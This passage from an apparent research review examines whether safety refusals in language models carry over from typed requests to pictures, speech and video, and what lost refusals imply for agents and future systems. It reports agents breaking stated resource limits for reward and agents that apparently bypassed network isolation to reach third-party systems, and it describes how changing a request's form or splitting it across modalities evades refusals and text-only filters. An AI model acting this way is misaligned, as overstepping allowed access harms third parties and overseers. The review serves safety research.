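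On both tests, training on preference pairs reduced harmful help more than training on reasons did. Subtracting the rates of both kinds of error from 100 gives a combined score. With WildJailbreak as the harmful test, preference training scores 44, 65 and 49 for the three models, while training on reasons scores 12, 61 and 39. With StrongREJECT, training on reasons scores higher for Gemma (91 against 68) and Qwen3 (72 against 64), but not for Llama. The comparison isn't quite even, because preference training used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods shared a set of 20,000.

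Training on reasons did change how the models produced refusals. In all three models, the refusal directions from training on safe answers and on preference pairs were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasons. But a different internal process does not necessarily extend refusals to more forms of input. Qwen3-8B remained vulnerable to encoded text, the original example of mismatched generalization.

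All of these tests used typed text. We found no published experiment that trains a model on safety reasoning in text and then measures its refusals on image or speech inputs, though one may exist. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) used STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, to restore refusals that training on science and mathematics problems had weakened. A small part of the set was enough, but the safety tests again used typed text. *OmniGuard* (2025) examines whether safety reasoning transfers to modalities left out of training, but in guard models, which don't have to refuse requests themselves.

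In *MSR-Align*, Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained three vision-language models on examples that pair pictures with the reasons for a safe answer. Each example describes what is relevant in the picture, connects the request to a written safety rule and then justifies the answer. The trained models gave safe answers to at least 95% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench. When trained instead on SPA-VL or BeaverTails-V, two datasets without such reasoning, the same models gave safe answers to between 59% and 72%.

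The gap is large, but the reasons may not explain it, because the datasets also differed in their pictures, requests and sizes. The paper gives the size of its own dataset as both 1,000 and 11,930 examples. A model could also score well on this test by refusing indiscriminately. Even if the reasons do account for the gain, Xia and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same kind of input, so the result can't show whether reasons taught in text would help with a picture.

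## Does the loss shrink as models become more capable?

One prediction from the evidence so far is that the loss will shrink through convergence. More capable models represent the same content similarly as text, images or speech, so a refusal learned in one form also appears in the others. Answers to ordinary questions support this prediction, since van Sprang and colleagues found that consistency between text and pictures rose from 64.6% in the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL to 84.7% in the 32B version.

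Under the coverage prediction, which extends the idea of mismatched generalization, each new ability can open a gap before safety training covers it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits this pattern, since it refused far fewer harmful requests when it had to respond by marking a picture than when it could answer in words. Both predictions could be right, because safety training could close older gaps while new abilities create others.

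### Three omni-modal models

Guo and colleagues tested three unmodified models on safety and ordinary ability. MMMU-Pro contains academic questions with pictures, and MMAU contains questions about sound. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | Unsafe, images | MMAU accuracy | Unsafe, audio | Unsafe, audio with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 25.0 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 56.6 | 48.8 |
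| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 43.4 | 86.4 | 76.2 | 57.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 50.0 | 83.8 | 77.6 | 20.8 | 22.4 |

The newest Qwen model was much safer than the older one on audio, but no safer on images. This comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because size, generation and training all changed together. Even the difference in size is ambiguous. Qwen3-Omni has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it does roughly as much computation per token as the 3B model.

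Greater ability with sound doesn't explain the improvement on audio. MiniCPM-o-4.5 scored 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on the sound questions but was no safer on audio alone. Qwen3-Omni was only 1.4 points more accurate than MiniCPM, but its unsafe rate was 37 points lower. Different safety training is a more likely cause. Without rates for typed requests, we can't tell whether Qwen3-Omni loses fewer refusals on audio or refuses more requests in every form.

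Models may have made real progress that the image column doesn't show, because it counts harmless answers as unsafe. Pan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the picture-and-text forms that the column probably averages, and found that it refused 51% of requests on average and gave harmful help with only 5%. The rule used by Guo and colleagues, which counts every answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe, would have put its unsafe rate at 49%. Harmful help could therefore have fallen a lot even if the rate in the column stayed near 83%.

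On MM-SafetyBench, another set of pictures with text, the unsafe rate fell from 76.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to 58.1% for Qwen3-Omni. But the set includes questions about law, finance and health that many people would want a model to answer. Pan and colleagues left out five of its 13 categories because they were not universally harmful. Guo and colleagues sampled all 13 about equally, so a model that answered everything in those five and refused everything else would have an unsafe rate close to 40%.

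### Models from the same family

Comparing models within the same family removes some of these differences. The table uses Pan and colleagues' results for divided requests, with the key phrase either written in a picture or spoken. The last two columns show the increase in harmful help over typed requests, in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful help, typed (%) | Extra with a picture | Extra with speech |
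|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 36.2 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.3 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, preview | 8.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2 | 13.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

The larger Qwen model gave less help with harmful requests in every form shown in the table, but the gaps between forms were no smaller. Its consistency score across all 24 forms was 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the smaller model.

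The comparison between Flash and Pro is the best evidence here that the loss shrinks as models become more capable. The two models were equally safe on typed requests, but Pro, the more capable one, lost far less safety when part of the request was a picture or a recording. Google may have given Pro more or different safety training, so capability is not the only possible cause.

The changes between the preview and final versions fit the coverage prediction better, because harmful help fell more for typed requests than for spoken ones. Flash's rate of harmful help halved for typed requests, fell by about a third for requests with a picture, and hardly changed for requests with speech (29.1% to 28.0%). Pro's rate fell from 10.0% to 4.2% for typed requests, but only from 14.6% to 13.9% when the key phrase was spoken with added noise.

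Pan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in which only the safety training changed. They trained MiniCPM-o-2.6 on HH-Harmless, a set of typed preference pairs. The rate of harmful help fell from 15.6% to 5.7% for typed requests, from 62.3% to 40.5% for requests with a picture, and from 49.8% to 26.8% for requests with speech.

For pictures, the gap shrank from 47 to 35 percentage points, but it grew as a ratio. The model had been 4 times as likely to give harmful help when a picture was involved, and was now 7 times as likely. The difference in points shows how many extra harmful answers the change of form produces, while the ratio shows how much someone seeking harmful help would gain by changing the form. Text training improved safety in every form here, but it removed a larger share of the failures on text.

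### What developers report

Developers rarely publish matched pairs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives rates of safe responses for models from GPT-5.1 to the three GPT-5.6 models, the strongest of which is Sol. GPT-5.1 already responded safely to 98.1% to 99.9% of harmful requests that combine text and images, depending on the category. This left little room for improvement, and no category's rate had changed by more than two points by GPT-5.6 Sol.

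Most of the text scores in the same document are lower than the image scores. In the hate category, GPT-5.1 responded safely to 80.8% of typed requests and 98.1% of requests with images. OpenAI built the text test around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, so the requests differ in difficulty as well as form, and the gap doesn't show that images made the model safer.

Changes over time are more informative because they compare results on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, gives results at the lowest reasoning setting, where a model does little or no thinking before it answers. The table combines these with the July results for reasoning models and shows the percentage of safe responses in the self-harm category.

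| Model | Text | Text with image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August, lowest setting | 93.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 91.7 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 94.5 | 98.9 |

In the first four rows, safety on text inputs and safety on image inputs rise together. Convergence would produce this pattern, but so would safety training on both kinds of input.

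Reasoning seems to reduce unsafe responses more when prompts include images than when they are text alone. Between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 with reasoning, unsafe responses fell from 15.6% to 8.3% for text and from 13.2% to 1.7% for text with images. The two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol differ in the same direction. This would fit the finding by Sun and colleagues that pictures make models reason less, if a reasoning model does the reasoning it would otherwise skip. But these versions may differ in more than how long they reason, and OpenAI warns that scores from separate system cards are generally not directly comparable.

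The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next flagship was generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on image inputs, and that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives only changes from the previous model, 0.10 points for text and 0.33 points in the opposite direction for images, so readers can't calculate the gap between text and images. Neither GPT-5.6 document includes a test of harmful requests by voice, so the evidence on speech comes mainly from academic studies.

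Independent tests also show that a high overall score with images can hide large differences between kinds of harm. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared models from several developers. GPT-5.2 ranked first on the standard image tests, where 92.14% of its responses were safe, according to the report's project page. The models did well on SIUO, which pairs a picture and a text that are harmless separately but together call for a harmful answer. They did much worse on memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge, with scores as low as 44%. The report has no matching text-only results for these tests, so they don't show how much safety the models lose when a request includes an image.

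### Safety filters outside the model

Chatbot users interact with both a model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra with classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer as the model produces it. Another system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs. If such a filter catches the harmful answers a model gives to pictures, the product will show no loss even though the model's refusals are as inconsistent as before.

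In the August results, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 91.4% of difficult text requests for sexual content, down from 97.0% for the model it replaced. OpenAI adds a filter to the finished product to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, so someone who tested only the product might miss the decline in the model.

OpenAI switched off system-level safeguards for its text tests, so those tests are better evidence about the model itself. OpenAI does not say in either GPT-5.6 document that it did the same for the image tests. For the Gemini models, Pan and colleagues could test only what Google's commercial service returned.

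Filters can also create a gap. If a filter checks only typed text, it could block a harmful typed request but miss the same request in a recording, even if the model behind it would have answered both. Some filters also check images. The monitor described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* is a multimodal model that checks both the text and the pictures users send to an image generator.

Separate counts would show whether the model refused a request or the filter blocked it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* distinguishes safe images from unsafe images that the filter blocked. It covers only image generation, but the same two counts could be made for spoken and typed requests.

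### Does the loss grow before it shrinks?

The loss of refusals could grow before it shrinks as models become more capable, because a model can't help with a request it doesn't understand. If we ignore accidental harmful answers, a model's overall rate of harmful help is the share of harmful requests in a new form that it understands, multiplied by the share of those that it helps with. In an invented example, a weak model understands 10% of the requests and helps with 60% of those, for an overall rate of 6%. A better model understands 80% and helps with half of those, for a rate of 40%. A still better one understands 95% and helps with 10% of those, for a rate of 9.5%. The rate would fall only once refusals increased enough to outweigh the gains in understanding.

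The loss grew with capability in the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, where GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and helped with more of them than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. There is much less evidence from images and speech. Pan and Guo both exclude misunderstood requests, so their figures measure only how often models help with requests they understand.

Tests on video give partial evidence. The six open models tested by Pan and colleagues understood less than 20% of the video requests overall, so they could not have given harmful help with more than that share. The Gemini models understood enough of the videos to be scored, and their loss of refusals was small at most. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful help with 7.7% of the videos it understood, compared with 4.2% of typed requests, and the figures for Pro were 8.1% and 4.2%. The preview version of Pro gave less harmful help with video than with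 text.

Guo and colleagues found that unsafe compliance with images rises slightly and then falls as accuracy on MMMU-Pro increases. This is not good evidence for the predicted curve, because the changes are small, the three models come from two developers, and MMMU-Pro tests academic knowledge and reasoning along with reading. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would take copies of one model saved at successive stages of its training and measure how many requests each copy could read and how many it helped with.

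### Joint training or added encoders?

If refusals transfer from text to images and speech because a model represents these inputs similarly, models trained on several modalities together should lose fewer refusals than language models with encoders added later. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) describes the model as part of a "natively multimodal" series, whereas most of the open models in the study by Pan and colleagues started from a finished language model.

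The consistency scores don't divide along these lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.58, with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B between them. MiniCPM-o-2.6 and VITA-1.5 scored lower, at 0.42 and 0.44, but they are also smaller, and their developers used other methods of safety training. Joint training may help, but these comparisons can't isolate its effect. A model can also be natively multimodal without having pictures or speech in its safety examples, and whether it had them could matter more than when the developer combined the modalities.

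### Why a closed gap doesn't prove depth

Suppose a future model produced exactly the same activations for a typed sentence and a recording of it. Its later layers would then treat the two alike, and it would refuse both at the same rate. Any weakness in how it refused typed requests would also appear in speech. If it refused 95% of harmful requests typed as commands but only 70% of the same requests typed in another grammatical form, its refusal rate for the recordings would show the same 25-point drop.

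Unified-IO2, a model trained from scratch on several modalities, is the extreme case, since it was consistent only because it was unsafe almost everywhere.

When refusals rely on a shared mechanism, a single change can also weaken them across languages and input types. Removing one refusal direction weakened refusals in many languages, and training Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless typed questions weakened its refusals of spoken requests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* found that every model it tested did well on standard tests but was much less safe under adversarial testing, both with text alone and with pictures.

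The disappearance of the loss is also weaker evidence against shallow training than it would have been in earlier models. In the earlier illustration, refusals that carried over to images and speech cut the odds of shallow training to a quarter of their previous value, which made sense for a model with safety training only on text. A model that represents all forms alike, or that was trained to refuse in each of them, would show little gap even if its training were shallow. If matching refusals are 80% likely when training is shallow and 90% likely when it isn't, someone who thought shallow training 50% likely would lower that only to 47% after observing them.

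Tests on inputs left out of training are more revealing. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on adversarial typed prompts written by attacker models, and took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. Astra refused at high rates across these tests, which is some evidence that its refusals extend beyond its training examples, although the new attacker's prompts may have resembled those used in training. The equivalent test for speech would leave spoken requests out of safety training and then compare refusals of typed and spoken versions of the same requests. Outsiders can't run this test on a finished commercial model because they don't know which kinds of input its safety training covered.

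## What can lost refusals tell us about a model's goals and its conduct as an agent?

Refusal tests measure only whether today's models decline requests in conversation. People often cite lost refusals when arguing about whether a model is safe to put in charge of a computer, or whether safety training will hold in far more capable systems. Those arguments extrapolate from refusing requests to avoiding harm in general, from answering questions to acting with tools, or from today's models to their successors. Each extrapolation requires an assumption that refusal counts cannot establish.

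### From refusing requests to avoiding harm

Inferring a model's goals or its conduct as an agent from lost refusals assumes that its refusals and its other careful behavior have a common source, so that a failure in one predicts failures in the rest.

Refusal is a narrow sample of those habits because it concerns a user with a harmful purpose. A model also avoids harm by not inventing a deduction when it helps with a tax return, and by asking about other medicines when someone asks which painkiller to take. Neither user wants anything harmful, and a refusal would only leave them without help.

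*Selective Generalization* describes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model only on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This broad effect from narrow training is some evidence that a model's refusals and the rest of its behaviour have a common source.

But other kinds of safety can also weaken while refusals remain, and vice versa. In the matched speech tests described earlier, recent models refused spoken requests about as often as typed ones, but with speech they were often less fair and worse at keeping secrets. A tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models were as safe with speech as with text. Removing OLMo-3's refusal direction ended its refusals but barely affected its moral judgements.

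The same training examples can fit different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. In this stage, models trained on synthetic documents about their model spec, a written account of how the model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. Good behaviour on the fine-tuning examples therefore does not show which values a model will apply elsewhere.

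Lost refusals are even weaker evidence of a model's goals. A model that answers a harmful spoken request may be helping because most of its training rewarded that. The refusal tests give no sign that any model wanted the harm to happen. Refusing every harmful request would not show that a model cared about preventing harm either, since it could have learned to decline those requests without any wider aim.

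### From answering questions to acting with tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by running programs, sending messages or changing records. It can do harm that nobody asked for. Told to free up space on a shared disk, for example, an agent might delete a colleague's files, even though the request contained nothing to refuse. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) recounts how, without any change of modality, OpenAI's agents bypassed their network isolation and got into third-party systems in 2026 while looking for solutions to their tasks.

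Shen's experiments show how training can produce this kind of conduct. He trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on tasks such as completing computing jobs with a limited number of external requests. The instructions stated the limit, but the software didn't enforce it, and exceeding it earned more reward than any strategy within the rules.

Training that rewarded only useful work raised the share of attempts that broke the limit from 27.1% to 75.0%. It also made the agent better at the job. The agent's useful work when it had permission to make more requests rose from 0.83 to almost 1, where 1 means all of the available work. A developer who looked only at the quality of the work would therefore have seen an improvement. The tests that turn a typed request into a recording involve no such training incentive.

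Extrapolating from lost refusals to agents therefore requires assuming that safe conduct generalises to new tasks as poorly as refusals generalise to new forms of input. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe conduct is inherently harder to generalise than the ability to do the task.

Their theory uses a simple mathematical system whose state x changes at each step:

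x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + D·w(t)

Here u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. The matrices A, B and D determine how much the old state, the action and the disturbance affect the next state. A task is a matrix Q, which sets the penalty for each departure from the resting state, and K(Q) is the best controller for that task. The ordinary controller maximises the average reward, while the safe one maximises the reward under the worst disturbances within a fixed limit.

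Slutzky and colleagues compare the two by their Lipschitz constants. This constant is the largest possible value of

‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

for any two tasks. A high value means that two similar tasks can need very different controllers, so learning one may help little with the other. Under certain technical conditions, they prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c · Lip(K_ordinary), with c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)]

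R sets how heavily actions are penalized, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on A, B and R. In a one-dimensional system where B and R are both 1, α is 1 and c is 1/(6a), where a is the size of A. If a is 0.05, the constant for the safe controller is at least 3.3 times the constant for the ordinary controller. If a is 0.25, c is 0.67, and the theorem no longer guarantees that safety is harder.

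The ratio can also be large because the ordinary problem is very easy. In the same example, another result shows that the ordinary controller's constant is at most 6a, or 0.3 when a is 0.05, so that controller barely has to change between tasks. In simulations, however, the estimated ratio stayed above 1 even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety rules or one that ignored them. One agent was a small neural network that steered a simulated four-rotor drone to a target position. One of its safe teachers avoided forbidden cubes of space, and another coped with the worst pushes from an outside force. The other agent was a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters, which created and handled customer records in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without instructions to follow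 safety rules such as warning users about invalid emails or telling them before saving personal information.

The table gives the imitation error, which measures how far the agent's actions were from its teacher's. The numbers are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden space | 0.61 | 144.7 |
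| Quadcopter | Handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On new customer-management tasks, the error rose by 9.4 for the agent with the safe teacher and by 1.1 for the other agent. The quadcopter illustrates why this might happen. Its direct flights to two nearby targets may be almost the same, but if it has to avoid a cube, it may need to pass on one side for the first target and on the opposite side for the second.

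These errors are departures from the safe teacher's behaviour, which are not always unsafe. A quadcopter that differs from its teacher may have entered a forbidden cube or taken another safe route. The main comparisons also do not include a teacher with an equally complicated rule unrelated to safety, so any extra requirement might have made imitation harder. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation, and other ways of training agents may generalise better.

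Their theory also cannot explain why speech models lost refusals. A new task can change what an agent must do to stay safe, but when a whole harmful request becomes a recording, the correct response is still to refuse. The loss of refusals on speech is therefore poor evidence for the theory.

### Where safety training carried over, and where it stopped

Shen tried a different kind of training, in which the agent learned from its own attempts. The reward was the same as before, minus 1 if the record of the attempt contained any breach of the rules. On the request-allowance tasks, this agent finished the job without a breach in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the untrained model and 25.0% for the one trained on useful work alone. It still used extra requests in 93.8% of attempts when the rules allowed them, so it had not simply learned to avoid them.

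This behaviour carried over to new tasks with different allowances and wordings. Shen counted "profitable" violations, which earned more than any strategy within the rules could have. The agent trained with the penalty committed one such violation in 288 attempts, compared with 10 for the untrained model and 135 for the one trained on useful work alone. It also broke the rules less often than the untrained model under a new scope of permission, in which each account had its own limit instead of sharing one. It committed violations, profitable or not, in 15 of 96 of these attempts, compared with 33 for the untrained model.

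Harder tests changed the rules themselves. The agents had trained only on resource limits, but now they needed a valid report and an approval before publishing their work, and a later instruction could make either one out of date. The table shows the percentage of attempts they completed without breaking a rule.

| Test | Untrained | Useful work only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence rules | 67 | 53 | 89 |
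| Changing evidence rules and permissions | 42 | 45 | 56 |
| Changing evidence rules, in a warehouse | 77 | 52 | 88 |
| Changing evidence rules, in public services | 27 | 33 | 46 |

With changing permissions added, the safety-trained agent still broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts, although it did all the useful work. Its gain over the untrained model fell from 22 to 14 percentage points.

Training raised the score by 19 points in public services and by 10 points in the warehouse. The score in public services was still low because the untrained model had started much lower there, so it isn't another failure to transfer. Both settings had the same underlying calculations and rules, and only the descriptions and the names of the tools differed. The surface of a task therefore affected the agents' compliance much as sentence form affects refusals.

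In one experiment, an agent's compliance did not carry over to new tasks. The agent, trained to repair software and certify the result, broke no rules in 48 attempts at that task. When Shen gave it new tasks with a spending limit, it broke the limit in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the untrained model. He describes this as protection that transferred, because an agent trained on useful work alone broke the limit 46 times. The safety training had avoided the damage done by training on useful work alone, but it had not made the model more compliant than before.

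Shen's results are compatible with those of Slutzky and colleagues because his agents always had the rules in their instructions, so they could improve by learning to obey whatever the instructions said. The inputs that Slutzky and colleagues list for their customer-management agent include the task and the web pages but no safety rules, so the agent had to infer the rules from its teacher's actions. A habit of reading and obeying stated limits might well transfer more easily than an unstated rule. Neither study isolates the effect of that difference. Shen also used a single 4-billion-parameter model and did not test whether his results change with model size.

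Training on documents about good conduct has produced mixed results for agents as well. Li and colleagues report that their method substantially reduced agentic misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about aligned behaviour affected scores on tests close to the training material, but on more realistic chat and agent tests, the model scored about the same whether the documents described aligned or misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls these findings early and limits them to the model it tested.

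### From today's models to their successors

Extrapolating to future systems means assuming that whatever makes abilities generalise further than refusals today will persist as models improve. Researchers have long disagreed about a broader version of this assumption, that a system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment (the fit between its aims and its developers' intentions).

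Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects AI systems' capabilities to generalise further than their alignment. He argues that systems can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so training pushes them towards general competence, but that nothing comparable pushes them towards their developers' objectives. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people who became clever enough to understand this did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception. He predicts that an AI system will at some point become highly skilled at tasks far outside its training, and that habits such as accepting shutdown will then fail.

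*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, adds that a model gets feedback on false beliefs that it doesn't get on wrong values. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. Its calculations will go wrong, and a capable model can trace the error and correct it. If it has instead learned a slightly wrong value, such as wanting people to depend on it, no calculation goes wrong, and the model will judge that value by the values it already has.

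Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, expects the reverse, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models, which score a chat model's answers, can be small additions to a large model and still work well. Language models also learn about human values from ordinary text, where people discuss them constantly. A cautious system can treat anything uncertain as bad, but a system that has to achieve something must handle uncertainty precisely. Such caution can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as the tests of over-refusal show.

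The evidence from image and speech inputs is a small example of what Soares describes, ability arriving before safety. LLaMA-Omni followed ordinary spoken requests about as well as a rival model but refused almost no harmful ones. The argument about feedback suggests a possible reason. Users can see the mistake when a model mishears a question, but an answer that helps with a harmful spoken request may work well, so only someone checking for safety will notice the failure.

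Other results fit his account less well. Some models kept nearly all their refusals when a whole request was presented as speech or a picture, and ordinary abilities such as arithmetic also sometimes failed to carry over to pictures.

The most helpful evidence for Millidge is that some models recognised harm in spoken requests but helped anyway, which suggests that their ability to judge harm carried over to speech better than their refusals did. But weaker models mostly missed the harm, and even strong ones often misjudged pictures and texts that were dangerous only in combination. The models' failure to refuse requests they recognised as harmful also relates to a problem Millidge leaves open. He says he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns partly by habit.

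The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Millidge's reasons are mostly about whether a system can judge outcomes by human values, while Soares is concerned with what it will pursue. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, so a model that better recognizes harm in recordings should not change his mind. His prediction is also about systems that have already made a large leap in general ability, so it is hard to test on current chatbots. He concedes that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now may keep doubting him until it is too late.

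*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, reconciles the two claims partly by comparing how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes. Refusal tests on speech and images give a model one request and stop after its answer. They provide little evidence about a system that sets its own intermediate goals and works unsupervised for weeks, the case where the disagreement matters most.

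### Must safeguards be as sophisticated as the model?

Wei and colleagues concluded from their 2023 tests that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. Otherwise, people can exploit abilities that the safeguards cannot handle. They also argued that scaling alone would not solve the problem, because it would leave competing objectives in place and could make mismatched generalization worse if developers did not extend the safety training accordingly. The mixed trends across recent models are compatible with this argument.

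The claim is convincing if parity means that a safeguard covers the same inputs as the model, which a text-only filter on a speech model doesn't. It is less convincing if parity means matching the model's general intelligence, because a simple detector can read the activations of the model it protects and use the model's own representation of a picture. The detector based on refusal words worked well on pictures for this reason, which is close to Millidge's point about small reward models. However, such a detector can't find a harm that the activations don't represent. Millidge also warns that a powerful system trained against a weaker judge may find the judge's mistakes.

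How hard it is to detect an agent's violations depends on the rule. In Shen's resource tasks, a program far simpler than the agent can detect every breach of the allowance by adding up requests. Counting requests can't show whether an agent has deleted a file that somebody still needed. Guarding against that requires an understanding of the task and its consequences, so the case that the safeguard must be as capable as the agent is much stronger.
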